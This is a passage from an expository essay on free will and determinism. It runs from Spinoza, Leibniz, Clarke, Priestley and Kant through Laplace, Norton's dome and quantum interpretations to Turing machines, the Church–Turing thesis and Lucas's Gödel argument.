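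Spinoza still used the word "free". In the same letter he called a thing free if it exists and acts solely from the necessity of its own nature, which strictly only God does. In the *Ethics*, published after his death in 1677, he described a kind of freedom that people can have by degrees. In his view, an emotion controls us less once we understand it clearly, so the better we understand what moves us, the more our actions come from ourselves. Tschirnhaus had also objected that necessity would excuse all wickedness. Spinoza replied that wicked people are no less harmful when they are wicked from necessity. His reply is close to what Hobbes told Bramhall and leaves out the same thing.

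The French materialist Baron d'Holbach also declined to call human choices free. In *The System of Nature* (1770), he described a thirsty man who wants to drink from a fountain but holds back when someone tells him the water is poisoned. D'Holbach said that the fear of death stopped the man just as necessarily as thirst had made him want to drink, though people would call his choice free. He thought society may still restrain criminals, just as a farmer may build a dyke against a river that threatens his field.

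Hobbes would have agreed with almost all of this and still called the man free, because nothing stopped the man from doing as he wished. Hobbes and d'Holbach disagreed about what the word "free" requires, and no discovery about the brain could have settled that disagreement.

### Leibniz's free automaton

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz* suggests that his greatest concern was to reconcile the freedom that moral responsibility requires with the determinism that the new sciences seemed to imply. Leibniz did not think that wheels could perceive anything, as his example of the mill shows. But he thought that the soul passes through its states in a fixed order, each arising from the one before, without any influence from the body. In a passage from 1695 that Roinila quotes, he compared the soul to a "spiritual or formal automaton", "but a free one" if it has a share of reason.

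Leibniz thought a choice was free because its reasons "incline without necessitating". *Leibniz on Evil* (Holmes, 2026) discusses a passage in which Leibniz says that God determines our choice by what seems most desirable to us, but "without at all necessitating" it. Leibniz called something necessary if its opposite is a contradiction. It is necessary, for example, that a triangle has three sides. Julius Caesar's decision to cross the Rubicon was certain, since God knew what Caesar was like and what would seem best to him, but it was not necessary, because there is no contradiction in the idea of Caesar not crossing.

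Leibniz's own logic made it hard for him to say even this. His arithmetic of concepts depended on the idea that a statement is true when its subject contains its predicate. He believed this holds for individuals too, so a complete concept of Caesar would contain the crossing of the Rubicon. A Caesar who didn't cross it would then seem to be a contradiction.

Leibniz took his answer from mathematics. To find the largest number that divides both 15 and 6, one subtracts 6 from 15 as often as possible, which leaves 3, and then subtracts 3 from 6 until nothing is left, so the answer is 3. The same procedure never ends for the side and diagonal of a square, because there is always a remainder. Leibniz proposed that necessary truths are like the pair of whole numbers, because analysing their concepts leads to an identity in a finite number of steps. He thought that the analysis of truths about Caesar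 never ends and that only God sees the whole of it.

The distinction between certain and necessary is real, but it doesn't show that people are free, as Leibniz needed it to. A stone could fail to fall without contradiction, so its fall is also contingent, yet nobody thinks the stone is free. Leibniz could reply that only a rational soul acts on its view of what is good. That does distinguish people from stones, but then people are free because they act on reasons, and the absence of a contradiction adds nothing. It also matters little to Caesar's freedom whether a proof of what he will do has finitely many steps, since given everything about him, he was only ever going to do one thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* accordingly lists compatibilism among the positions he argued for.

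Leibniz also spoke of "moral necessity". Clarke, an English clergyman and ally of Newton, took this to mean only that a good being cannot do evil as long as it stays good, and complained that such a necessity was irrelevant to a dispute about freedom. Adams (2004), in *Moral Necessity*, finds the complaint somewhat plausible but thinks Leibniz sometimes used the phrase in a richer, metaphysical sense.

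### Agents that move themselves

In letters exchanged with Clarke in 1715 and 1716, Leibniz compared motives to weights on a balance. Clarke replied that a balance is passive, while a mind that has looked at its motives moves itself. In 1717 Anthony Collins, an English landowner and freethinker, published *A Philosophical Enquiry Concerning Human Liberty*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins*, the book defends a compatibilist form of determinism and rejects freedom of the will. Clarke repeated his point in an answer to Collins, which he printed that year in *A Collection of Papers*, the same volume as his letters to Leibniz.

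Collins held that a person is as much a necessary agent as a clock is, though the person also has sensation and intelligence. Clarke (1717) thought that "necessary agent" was a contradiction in terms. He argued that to act is to begin a motion, so a thing that moves only because something else has moved it does not act, whether or not it can feel. By this definition, neither a clock nor a person as Collins described one would ever act.

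Collins believed that our last judgement about what is best determines what we do. Clarke replied that judging is passive, because we cannot help how things appear to us, and that nothing passive can cause something active. He thought a judgement gives us an occasion to act, and we then act on it by our own power. If he was right, no mechanism could be free, since each part of a mechanism moves only when another part moves it.

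But Clarke's rule that something passive cannot cause something active is nearly the same as the claim in dispute. Collins thought that whenever someone came in out of the rain, their judgement caused the action. Clarke also had trouble explaining why a self-moving agent does one thing rather than another. If the agent's reasons determine the choice, Clarke's position becomes something like Leibniz's. If they don't, nothing seems to explain why the agent came in rather than staying out.

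Priestley and his friend Richard Price, another Dissenting minister, argued about this in letters they published in 1778 as *A free discussion of the doctrines of materialism, and philosophical necessity*. Priestley had published *The Doctrine of Philosophical Necessity Illustrated* (1777) as an appendix to his book on thinking matter. He believed that necessity followed from materialism, though he thought he could prove it even if people had souls. He accepted that people can do whatever they will, and denied only that someone could have done two different things given the same state of mind, the same view of the matter and the same circumstances.

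Price replied that a free choice does have a cause, which is the person who makes it, and that motives are only the person's reasons. Priestley objected that this could not explain the difference between two choices. If Price could accept or refuse an invitation in exactly the same state of mind, he is the same in both cases, so naming him as the cause does not explain why he accepted. Price could answer that having a power of choice simply means being able to choose either way in the same state of mind, and neither man changed the other's mind.

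Priestley was more willing than Hobbes or Hume to say what people would have to give up if they accepted necessity. A man who regrets something may think he would act differently if he were in the same situation again. Priestley called this a deception, because the man is imagining himself with views he has acquired since. Strictly speaking, the man could not have acted otherwise, and Priestley accepted that a consistent believer in necessity could not feel remorse in the ordinary sense. He found this consoling, since he believed that God had arranged every cause for the best. Mills, in *Joseph Priestley and the Intellectual Culture of Rational Dissent, 1752-1796*, argues that materialism and determinism became the philosophical foundation of Socinian theology, a form of Christianity that rejected the Trinity.

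Thomas Reid, a Scottish minister and philosopher, gave the fullest defence of self-motion in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). He compared a motive to advice, which may influence a man but leaves the decision to him. He also asked how his opponents knew that the strongest motive always wins. If they call a motive the strongest because it won, their claim cannot be tested. If they measure strength another way, such as by how hard a desire is to resist, then people sometimes act against the strongest motive. This is a good objection to a slogan that Reid's opponents relied on heavily, but it doesn't show that motives are not causes. Reid also admitted that he could not explain how a person exerts the power he described.

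### Kant and the turnspit

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, also published in 1788, Kant wrote that the freedom compatibilists offered was no better than "the freedom of a turnspit", a clockwork device for roasting meat, which also moves by itself once wound up. He was thinking of Leibniz in particular. By the "mechanism of nature" he meant the necessity with which each event in time follows from earlier ones, and he said that the things involved need not be material machines. A spiritual automaton driven by ideas would be no freer than a material one driven by springs.

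His reason was that whatever I do now follows by law from what happened before, and the past is no longer in my power. It makes no difference that the causes are my own thoughts and desires, since those had causes too.

A compatibilist can answer Kant that a turnspit is a poor model of a person. It would go on turning if the meat fell off, while a cook would stop and pick it up. This difference matters for what we can expect from a cook, but Kant would have said that it only makes the mechanism more elaborate. His objection stands for anyone who thinks that controlling an action requires controlling what led to it, a view Hobbes and Hume did not hold.

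Yet Kant also denied that free actions are exceptions to natural law. He wrote that if we knew a man's character and every influence on him, we could calculate the man's future conduct as certainly as an eclipse, and the man would still be free. To make sense of this, Kant distinguished things as they appear to us, in space and time, from things as they are in themselves. In his view, natural law governs the man's actions as they appear, but the man as he is in himself is not in time, so no earlier event determines his choice.

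Kant inferred this freedom from duty and did not claim to observe it. He imagined a prince who orders a man, on pain of death, to give false evidence against someone innocent. The man may not be sure he would refuse, but he will admit without hesitation that he could, because he knows he ought to. A determinist need not accept the inference. Hobbes would say the man could refuse if he wanted to, and that this is all anyone means by "could".

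Kant's solution also creates problems. If a man's free choice lies outside time, it cannot come after he has thought about the prince's order, and it is hard to see how he could later change his mind or become a better person. His action also has causes that go back before his birth, and Kant could not say how a timeless choice fits with them. Some later readers take the two standpoints more modestly, as two ways of thinking about the same person. We explain people's actions when we study them, and we weigh reasons when we have to decide what to do. This reading does not need a choice outside time, but it has to explain why a person whose every action follows from the past is freer than the turnspit, a question Kant thought Leibniz had failed to answer.

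## Do the laws of physics fix every event in advance?

Kant thought that if we knew enough about a man, we could calculate his conduct as we calculate an eclipse. The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace made a similar claim about the whole universe. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), he imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that could analyse all this information. It could then describe the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom in one formula, and "nothing would be uncertain" to it. Laplace included people in this. Just before the passage, he called it an illusion to think that the will ever chooses without motives.

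Van Strien (2014), in *Continuity, Causality and Determinism in Mathematical Physics*, argues that Laplace based his determinism on Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason rather than on Newton's physics. This principle, the only justification Laplace gave, is that nothing happens without a reason why it happens that way and not another. To calculate the future from Newton's laws, the intelligence would also need to know how fast everything was moving, which Laplace did not mention. The equations of motion would need to have only one solution, and in 1814 no mathematician had proved that they always do.

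### Determinism without the intelligence

Laplace's image combines determinism with predictability, but a chaotic system can be deterministic without being predictable, because tiny differences at the start soon become large. Philosophers therefore usually leave out Laplace's intelligence and compare possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. *Deterministic Theories* (Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall, 2025) traces the most influential definition to the American philosopher David Lewis, who in 1983 called a system of laws deterministic if no two worlds that obey it perfectly ever diverge.

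In symbols, let W(t) be the complete state of world W at time t. A theory is deterministic if, for any two worlds W and V that obey its laws,

if W(t) = V(t) at some time t, then W(s) = V(s) at every time s.

This covers the past as well as the future. Arguments about free will need only the future to be fixed, but the laws of physics, if they are deterministic, usually fix both.

Suppose a world contains only a lamp, and a law makes the lamp switch between on and off every second. Two such worlds that match at noon will always match, so the law is deterministic. If the law is changed so that a lamp that is off may either stay off or come on, two worlds that match at noon can differ a second later. The lamp is still just as mechanical, because it obeys a law and nothing in it has a goal.

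A world can also be deterministic without being mechanical. Suppose Aristotle's stones really did fall in order to reach the centre of the world, and always took the same path at the same speed from any given starting point. Each stone would have only one possible future, but a purpose would explain its motion. So anyone who argues that the past fixes every choice because the brain is a mechanism still has to show that the laws of physics are deterministic.

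The definition refers to the state of the whole world because no smaller set of facts is enough to guarantee an event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when a football game starts on television. His thirst and his memories of other Saturdays help to explain the trip, but they do not guarantee it, because the phone might ring or he might decide not to go. They also look more like Ted's reasons than like a threat to his freedom. If determinism is true, the state of the entire world in, say, 1900, together with the laws of physics, guarantees the trip, and Ted had no control over either.

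Philosophers disagree about what it takes for two worlds to match, such as whether swapping two identical particles would result in a different world. Halvorson and colleagues think that the mathematics of each theory should settle such cases. The answer can affect whether a theory counts as deterministic, but it hardly matters for free will, since people do the same things whether or not the particles are swapped.

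### A ball that may or may not move

Newton's mechanics was long the standard example of a deterministic theory. In 2003 the philosopher of physics John Norton described a simple case in which it allows more than one future. Norton, in *The Dome*, puts a ball on top of a perfectly smooth and rigid dome. The ball has mass but no size. If r is the distance from the top, measured along the surface, then the surface at that point is lower than the top by

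h = (2/3g) r^(3/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The steepness of the surface (the sine of its angle to the horizontal) is the rate at which h grows with r, which is √r/g. Gravity pulls the ball along the surface with g times the steepness, so for a ball of unit mass Newton's second law gives

r'' = √r

where r'' is the ball's acceleration away from the top.

At the top r is zero, so nothing pulls the ball sideways. If it starts there at rest, one solution is that it stays there, with r = 0 at all times. But for any time T there is also a solution in which the ball stays at the top until T and then moves off:

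r = 0 up to time T, and r = (t − T)⁴/144 afterwards.

Differentiating this twice gives an acceleration of (t − T)²/12, which is the square root of (t − T)⁴/144, as the equation requires. Six seconds after T, for example, the ball is 9 metres from the top and accelerating at 3 metres per second per second, the square root of 9.

In one possible world the ball stays at the top forever, and in another it leaves after an hour. Both worlds obey Newton's laws and match for the first hour, but then they diverge. Newton's laws are therefore not deterministic by Lewis's definition.

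This is consistent with Newton's first law, by which a body at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it, though it seems to break it. At time T the ball is still at the top, where both the force and its acceleration are zero. At any later time it is away from the top, and there is a force to match its acceleration. The motion has no first moment at which we could ask what pushed the ball, because T is the last moment of rest and at any moment after T the ball has already been moving for some time.

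Norton makes the motion seem less odd by reversing it. If someone slides the ball up from the rim too slowly, it falls back, and if they slide it too fast, it goes over the top. At exactly the right speed, it comes to rest at the top, where it can stay. Newton's laws also allow the reverse motion, in which the ball rests at the top for a time and then slides off. This doesn't work on a hemisphere, because the ball would take forever to reach the top, but it does work on other shapes. *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems* (2020) describes a whole family of hills, due to the philosopher David Malament, that includes Norton's dome.

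Newton's laws do not even give the probability that the ball will leave at a particular time. If it were equally likely to leave in every second of an infinite future, the chance for each second would have to be zero. Those chances would add up to zero, so the ball would never leave. We could assume a constant rate of departure, but nothing about the ball, the dome or gravity determines that rate.

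### Is the dome a fair example?

Critics have objected that the force on the ball changes too abruptly near the top. In 1876 the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz showed that an equation of this kind has only one solution if the force meets a smoothness condition. There must be some number K such that the difference in force between any two points is never more than K times the distance between them. Norton's dome has no such number, because the ratio of force to distance grows without limit as the ball gets closer to the top. At a distance of 0.01 from the top the force is 0.1, or ten times the distance, and at 0.0001 it is 0.01, or a hundred times the distance.

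Some philosophers think that Newtonian mechanics has always tacitly included a condition like this. Norton (2008), in a later paper also called *The Dome*, replies that Lipschitz's condition guarantees a single solution but is not always necessary for one, so requiring it might also rule out harmless systems. He also points out that for most of the theory's history, physicists defined it by Newton's three laws alone. They could add a fourth law to exclude the dome, but they would then have put determinism into the theory rather than found it there.

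In *The Norton dome and the nineteenth century foundations of determinism* (2014), van Strien reports that the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson had already found equations in 1806 that, like Norton's, allow a body more than one path. Poisson called this "a kind of paradox", because he was sure that the motion of a body had to be determined, and he chose the solution in which the body stays still. In the 1870s Joseph Boussinesq used such cases to defend free will, arguing that the will could direct matter along one of the possible paths without breaking any law of mechanics. According to van Strien's short version of the same paper, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand objected that the equations are only approximations, so real systems need not share their indeterminism.

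Bertrand's objection is a good one, and the dome is very different from any real system. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome*, prove that a rigid ball of any size greater than zero will stay at the top if it starts there exactly at rest. Near the top, the ball's centre follows a gentler curve than the surface does, so the ball would take infinitely long to leave, as it would on a hemisphere. A real dome would also bend under the ball's weight, and quantum mechanics does not allow a ball to be both exactly at the top and exactly at rest.

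Norton agrees that nobody could build the dome, which he intends as a test of Newton's theory, not as a description of the world. He can also get the same equation without a dome, from a sphere of electric charge that is densest at its centre. Chen and Kuo's proof does not apply to that version. Norton has shown that Newton's three laws do not guarantee a single future, but this gives no reason to think that anything in a brain behaves like the ball on his dome.

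Newton's theory has other gaps. It sets no limit on speed, and in 1992 the mathematician Zhihong Xia proved that the gravity between five bodies can throw them infinitely far apart in a finite time. The same motion in reverse would bring bodies in from infinitely far away, though nothing in the earlier state of the world showed that they were coming. Einstein's special relativity rules this out because it lets nothing travel faster than light, so it is more favourable to determinism than Newton's physics.

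### What quantum mechanics leaves open

The claim that physics has refuted determinism usually rests on quantum mechanics. About half the atoms in a piece of radium-226 will decay within 1,600 years, but the theory does not predict when any particular atom will decay. If no further fact determines when an atom will decay, then its decay is the kind of case that Hobbes's proof of necessity overlooked.

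The Schrödinger equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, is deterministic. It describes how a system's wavefunction, the mathematical representation of its state, changes over time. But a wavefunction often combines several possible results, such as "decayed" and "not decayed", while a detector shows only one. Physicists disagree about how to explain this, and only some of their explanations are deterministic.

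In the Copenhagen interpretation, which was standard for much of the twentieth century, a measurement makes the wavefunction collapse at random to one of the possible results. The theory gives the probability of each result, but nothing determines which one occurs. Critics object that the interpretation doesn't make clear what counts as a measurement. The physicists GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber avoided this problem in 1986 with another indeterministic theory, in which collapses happen at random whether or not anyone is measuring.

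In the many-worlds interpretation, which comes from Hugh Everett's work of 1957, the wavefunction never collapses. Every result occurs, each in its own branch, and the whole develops deterministically. David Bohm's theory of 1952 is also deterministic but has only one world. Its particles always have definite positions, and an extra equation determines their motion from the wavefunction. Results look random because nobody can know the exact starting positions. If those positions have the right statistical distribution, the theory makes the same predictions as the Copenhagen interpretation.

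Therefore, no experiment that both theories describe could show which is right, but there are other reasons to prefer one to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has yet extended Bohm's approach to cover everything in modern particle physics, and that one attempt to extend it, by John Bell, brings chance back in. But the encyclopedia also calls quantum mechanics one of the best prospects for a genuinely deterministic theory in modern times. Physics has not settled whether determinism is true.

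The British astronomer Arthur Eddington was much more confident. In *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), he wrote that because of quantum theory, physics was no longer committed to deterministic law, and science had therefore withdrawn its moral opposition to free will. This removes an objection to free will but does not show that anyone has it. Eddington also saw that a random jump by one atom was unlikely to decide what a person does. He doubted that a wrong jump in Einstein's brain would have caused a mistake in the theory of relativity. He concluded that the mind must affect large groups of atoms together, by changing the odds of what they do.

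But quantum mechanics does specify the odds. If minds changed the odds, the theory's predictions would be wrong inside brains, and nobody has observed this. If minds do not change the odds, Eddington's indeterminism means that some events in the brain are random, but the mind has no control over how they turn out.

In 2006, the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen published the "free will theorem", a result about quantum mechanics. Two distant experimenters each measure one of a pair of linked particles, and each chooses the directions in which to measure a property called spin. Conway and Kochen assume that the squares of the spin in three perpendicular directions are always two 1s and a 0, that both particles give the same result in the same direction, and that no influence travels faster than light. They prove that if the past does not fix the experimenters' choices, it does not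 fix the particles' results either. The proof relies on the fact that no way of assigning a 1 or a 0 to every direction in advance satisfies the first assumption. Conway and Kochen use "free" to mean only that the past does not fix an outcome. They assume that the experimenters are free in this sense, so the theorem is not evidence that they are. A determinist can reject that assumption, and Bohm's theory avoids the conclusion by allowing distant particles to affect each other instantly.

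### Would chance make anyone free?

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who believes in free will himself, explained in 2000 why undetermined human decisions would be a problem for it. In his example, Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing determines which way she will decide. She tells the truth. God then resets the universe a thousand times to exactly the state it was in a minute earlier, and lets it run again each time. Alice lies in about half the replays.

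Alice's values, her reasons and the care she takes are the same at the start of every replay, so none of them explains why she told the truth this time instead of lying. Her choice seems to be a matter of luck. Philosophers call this the luck objection. Saying that Alice herself caused the decision does not help, because she is the same Alice in every replay. Priestley gave Price the same reason.

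Robert Kane, another American philosopher, developed a detailed reply in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996) and later papers. He accepted that a person's character may determine most of what they do, but he thought they are fully responsible for this only if they helped to form that character through earlier choices that nothing determined. His best-known example is a businesswoman who is hurrying to an important meeting when she sees someone being attacked in an alley. She feels she ought to stop, but she is also ambitious and wants to go on. Kane suggested that she is trying to do both, and that each effort interferes with the other, so neither is certain to succeed. Whichever succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

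Kane compared the businesswoman to a man who brings his arm down on a glass table, trying to break it. If the glass breaks, he cannot excuse himself by saying that chance broke it, even if the outcome was undetermined. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that chance always removes responsibility. But the man was trying to do only one thing, which chance could only have prevented, whereas the businesswoman is trying to do two things, and chance seems to settle which of them she does. She could be responsible for whichever she does and still be lucky that it was the better one.

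Kane admitted that the uncertainty reduces her control over each effort, but thought it leaves her enough to be responsible. The uncertainty comes from a conflict in her own will, and she has reasons for either choice. He thought the loss of control was worth accepting because otherwise her character would be entirely the product of causes that existed before she was born, which is much the same objection Kant had made with the turnspit.

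Neither side has persuaded the other. Kane accepted that nothing before the choice explains why she stopped instead of going on, but he denied that responsibility requires such an explanation. Critics such as Alfred Mele think the difference between stopping and going on is still luck. Compatibilists add that she would have had more control if her reasons had settled the matter. Kane also suggested that chaotic activity in the brain might amplify quantum events until they affect a decision. His account depends on this, but nobody has shown that it happens.

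## Can everything a brain does be computed?

Hobbes thought that reasoning was reckoning, and Leibniz built a calculating machine, but neither had an exact definition of a calculation. Turing supplied one in 1936. He based it on the work of a human "computer", which then meant someone who worked through long sums by fixed rules. Thousands of people did this for businesses, governments and research institutes. Turing divided the work into steps so simple that a machine could carry them out.

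### A machine with six rules

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. It is always in one of a finite number of states, which keep track of its place in the work as a clerk's memory would. In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, the philosopher Jack Copeland lists six basic operations: reading a symbol, writing a symbol, moving one square left, moving one square right, changing state, and stopping.

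A machine that follows the table below adds one to a binary number. It starts in the "seek" state, with its head on the first digit.

| State | Symbol under the head | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek | 0 | move right | seek |
| Seek | 1 | move right | seek |
| Seek | blank | move left | carry |
| Carry | 1 | write 0, move left | carry |
| Carry | 0 | write 1 | stop |
| Carry | blank | write 1 | stop |

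Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary. The head passes over all four digits, reaches the blank square after them and moves back one square. It then changes the last two 1s to 0s, one at a time, changes the 0 before them to 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. These six rules work for a number of any length.

Turing also described a universal machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine. Its tape holds the other machine's table in code, and its own rules make it look up each entry and carry it out. Modern computers run programs in much the same way.

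But Turing machines cannot compute every well-defined function. An example of one they cannot compute is the halting function, which is 1 if a given Turing machine eventually stops on a given input, and 0 if it runs for ever. Some real numbers are uncomputable too, meaning that no program prints their digits. This is because we could put all possible programs in a numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are too many real numbers to list in this way.

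### What Church and Turing claimed

The American logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent definition independently and published it a few months before Turing. Both wanted to know what people can work out by an "effective" method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is effective if it meets four conditions:

- It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
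- It gives the result in a finite number of steps, if nobody makes a mistake.
- A person could carry it out with only paper and pencil, at least in principle.
- It takes no insight or ingenuity.

The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a person can obtain by an effective method. The converse is easy to show, because a person can follow a Turing machine's instructions by rote.

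Turing supported the thesis by considering the limits of a clerk, who can tell apart only a finite number of symbols, take in only so many squares at once, and have only a finite number of relevant states of mind. The thesis is also supported by the fact that several logicians defined effective calculation in very different ways, and all their definitions turned out to cover the same functions. Turing thought that every argument for the thesis rests in the end on intuition, so no one could strictly prove it. He wrote of a closely related thesis that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". But the evidence is very good, and few logicians doubt the thesis.

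### From clerks to brains

The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person can compute with pencil and paper. To show that a computer could reproduce whatever a brain does, we need a different claim, about physical systems. The encyclopedia calls it the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram, who published versions of it in 1985. It holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The thesis allows for approximation because many physical quantities seem to vary continuously, and a machine that works in discrete steps cannot represent all their possible values exactly.

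Many writers also call this second claim the Church–Turing thesis, or its "physical" form. Copeland complains that philosophers then treat it as something Church and Turing established, a mistake he calls the Church–Turing fallacy. One of his examples is the philosopher John Searle, who wrote in 1992 that Church's thesis trivially implies that a computer can simulate the operations of the brain. Another is Paul and Patricia Churchland's 1990 claim that Turing's results entail that a computer with the right program can "display any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever".

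Turing's results entail that a device could respond to its environment in a completely systematic way that no Turing machine could match. One example is a device that correctly answered every question about whether a Turing machine will halt. Turing described such a device, the "O-machine", in his doctoral thesis of 1938. It is a Turing machine with an extra part, an oracle, that supplies the values of a function no Turing machine can compute. He did not say how an oracle might work, and nobody has built one, but the idea is not contradictory.

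The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini points out in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (2007) that the thesis applies to functions that are already computable in the mathematician's sense, so it cannot show that anything, including what the brain does, is computable. It is still easy to confuse the thesis with a broader claim about physical processes. For example, Sevilla Molina and Rogstad's *Church-Turing thesis*, a wiki entry for AI alignment researchers, states the thesis for "effectively computable" functions and then restates it for every function "which can be computed by physical means".

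Copeland is right about the logic, but this gives us little reason to think that brains are uncomputable. The known candidates for uncomputable processes are all remote from biology. An "accelerating" Turing machine, which completes each step in half the time of the previous one, could complete infinitely many steps in a finite time and so compute the halting function, but it is purely theoretical. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave can start from a computable state and develop in an uncomputable way, though nobody knows whether the starting state is physically possible. More recently, Toby Cubitt and his colleagues proved that no general procedure can determine whether certain quantum materials have a gap above their lowest energy level. Cubitt admits that their model materials are rather artificial. A computer might also be able to simulate such a material step by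 step even if it could not determine whether the material has a gap.

Failing to simulate something is also weak evidence. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, Aaronson discusses a technical difficulty in simulating some particles on a grid, and objects to calling part of physics uncomputable just because the first method someone tried did not work. He separates what current methods can simulate from whether the physical thesis is true. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) uses the physical thesis to connect computer science with physics when he considers whether our universe is a simulation. The thesis is a reasonable working assumption, but it is an assumption about the laws of nature and could turn out to be wrong.

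### Turing's argument about the brain

Turing made his own case for the brain in a BBC talk of 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. His argument runs as follows:

1. A digital computer is universal. With the right program, it can replace any other calculating machine, meaning any machine that takes in data and later prints out results.
2. To make it do so, someone programs it to calculate what the other machine would print, and it then prints the same thing.
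3. The brain is a machine of this sort.
4. So a digital computer with the right program would behave like a brain.

Turing did not claim to have proved the third step. He said that a computer could not replace a bulldozer, a steam engine or a telescope, and he listed several assumptions that a critic could reasonably challenge.

One was that calculation could, in principle, predict what a brain does. Turing said that nobody knew how to do the calculation, and that Eddington had thought quantum mechanics made it impossible even in theory. He did not answer Eddington directly, but later in the talk, when he discussed how a machine might appear to have free will, he suggested connecting it to a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. Adding a source of chance in this way would also answer much of Eddington's objection. If chance events in the brain have computable odds, the computer can use its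 source of chance to produce events with the same odds. It would then do something the brain might have done, though perhaps not what the brain actually does.

Continuity raises a similar problem, which Turing had discussed a year earlier in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He granted that the nervous system does not move in separate steps, and that a small error in describing the impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. He compared it to a differential analyser, a calculating machine whose parts move continuously and whose answers are therefore slightly inexact. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what the analyser will print when asked for π, but it can pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, choosing 3.14 a little over half the time. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

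This is a good reply if the aim is to build something that passes for a person. It is less helpful for calculating what a particular person will decide, because an answer that a person could plausibly give may not be the one this person would give.

Turing also assumed that the computer would have enough storage and speed. He thought the machines of 1951 might be fast enough, but imitating a brain would probably take at least a hundred times the storage of the computer at Manchester. In 1950 he had put that machine's capacity at about 165,000 binary digits, so his minimum was roughly two megabytes, about the size of one photograph on a phone. That was probably far too low, since a human brain has something like a hundred trillion connections between its cells, but storage is no longer an objection in principle.

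The last assumption was that somebody would find the program, and Turing thought critics would be wisest to attack this one. He compared the task to writing a book about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island. The writer would be short of paper, but would also have no idea what to write. Turing believed someone would eventually find the program through a process resembling teaching.

Turing was right in one respect. Language models now converse well enough to pass his test, and they acquired this ability through training. But nobody made them by calculating what a brain would do, so their success shows that computation can produce humanlike conversation and leaves open whether it can reproduce everything that happens in a person's head.

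### Simulating a brain and being one

Turing said in his talk that if some machine is a brain, a computer that imitates it "will also be a brain", but a few lines later he claimed only that the computer would *behave* like one. The difference matters because a computer can simulate many things that are not computations.

A forecaster's computer can calculate where a hurricane will go, but the hurricane is not calculating anything, and the simulation produces no wind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives calculators as ordinary examples of things that compute, and rocks and raindrops as examples of things that do not. Simulating a calculator is therefore different from simulating a hurricane, because a laptop that simulates a calculator adding 7 and 5 does add them, and gets 12.

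The question is whether thinking is like adding, where a simulation does the real thing, or like a storm, where it doesn't. The answer may vary with the kind of thinking. A valid proof from a simulated mathematician is as good as any other. It is much less obvious that a simulated person with toothache is in pain, which is close to the question Leibniz raised when he imagined walking into the mill.

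Copeland points out that the question of whether the brain computes is also separate from the question of whether a Turing machine could simulate it. The two questions allow four positions:

| | A Turing machine could simulate the brain | No Turing machine could simulate the brain |
|---|---|---|
| **The brain computes** | The usual computational theory of mind | The brain is an O-machine |
| **The brain does not compute** | Searle | Penrose |

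Searle compares a simulation of the brain to a simulation of the weather and denies that running a program is enough for understanding. Copeland includes the possibility that the brain is an O-machine, without claiming that it is one, because many philosophers had assumed that a Turing machine must be able to carry out any computation the brain performs.

The argument from mechanism against free will requires only that a brain can be simulated. If a computer could work out in advance everything I will do, the worry about my free will would remain even if my brain, like the hurricane, was not computing anything. But someone who argues that a programmed machine could have a mind like ours has to show that the machine would have what the brain has, and an accurate simulation does not show that by itself.

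### Lucas's argument from Gödel

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought he could prove that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. His paper *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and exact rules for deriving further statements from them.

Gödel assigned numbers to statements and proofs, somewhat as Leibniz had assigned numbers to concepts, so that a statement about numbers could also be about proofs. For any formal system that includes simple arithmetic, he showed how to construct a statement, G, that is true if and only if the system has no proof of G. If the system proved G, G would be false. The system could then also prove that G is false, because checking a proof takes only simple arithmetic, and so it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore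 has no proof of G, which means that G is true.

Lucas argued from this theorem as follows:

1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, and can produce as true only what the system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a statement G that it cannot produce.
3. A person standing outside the system can see that G is true.
4. So, whatever machine anyone proposes as a model of the mind, a person can do something that it cannot.
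5. So the mind is not a machine.

Lucas cared about this largely because of free will. He thought mechanism was perhaps the most compelling argument against human freedom, and that his proof refuted it. He did not claim to have shown that people are free, and he accepted that other arguments against freedom remained.

The problem is the third premise. Gödel's proof shows us that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that an ordinary formal system of arithmetic can prove that conditional statement too. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that the machine is consistent.

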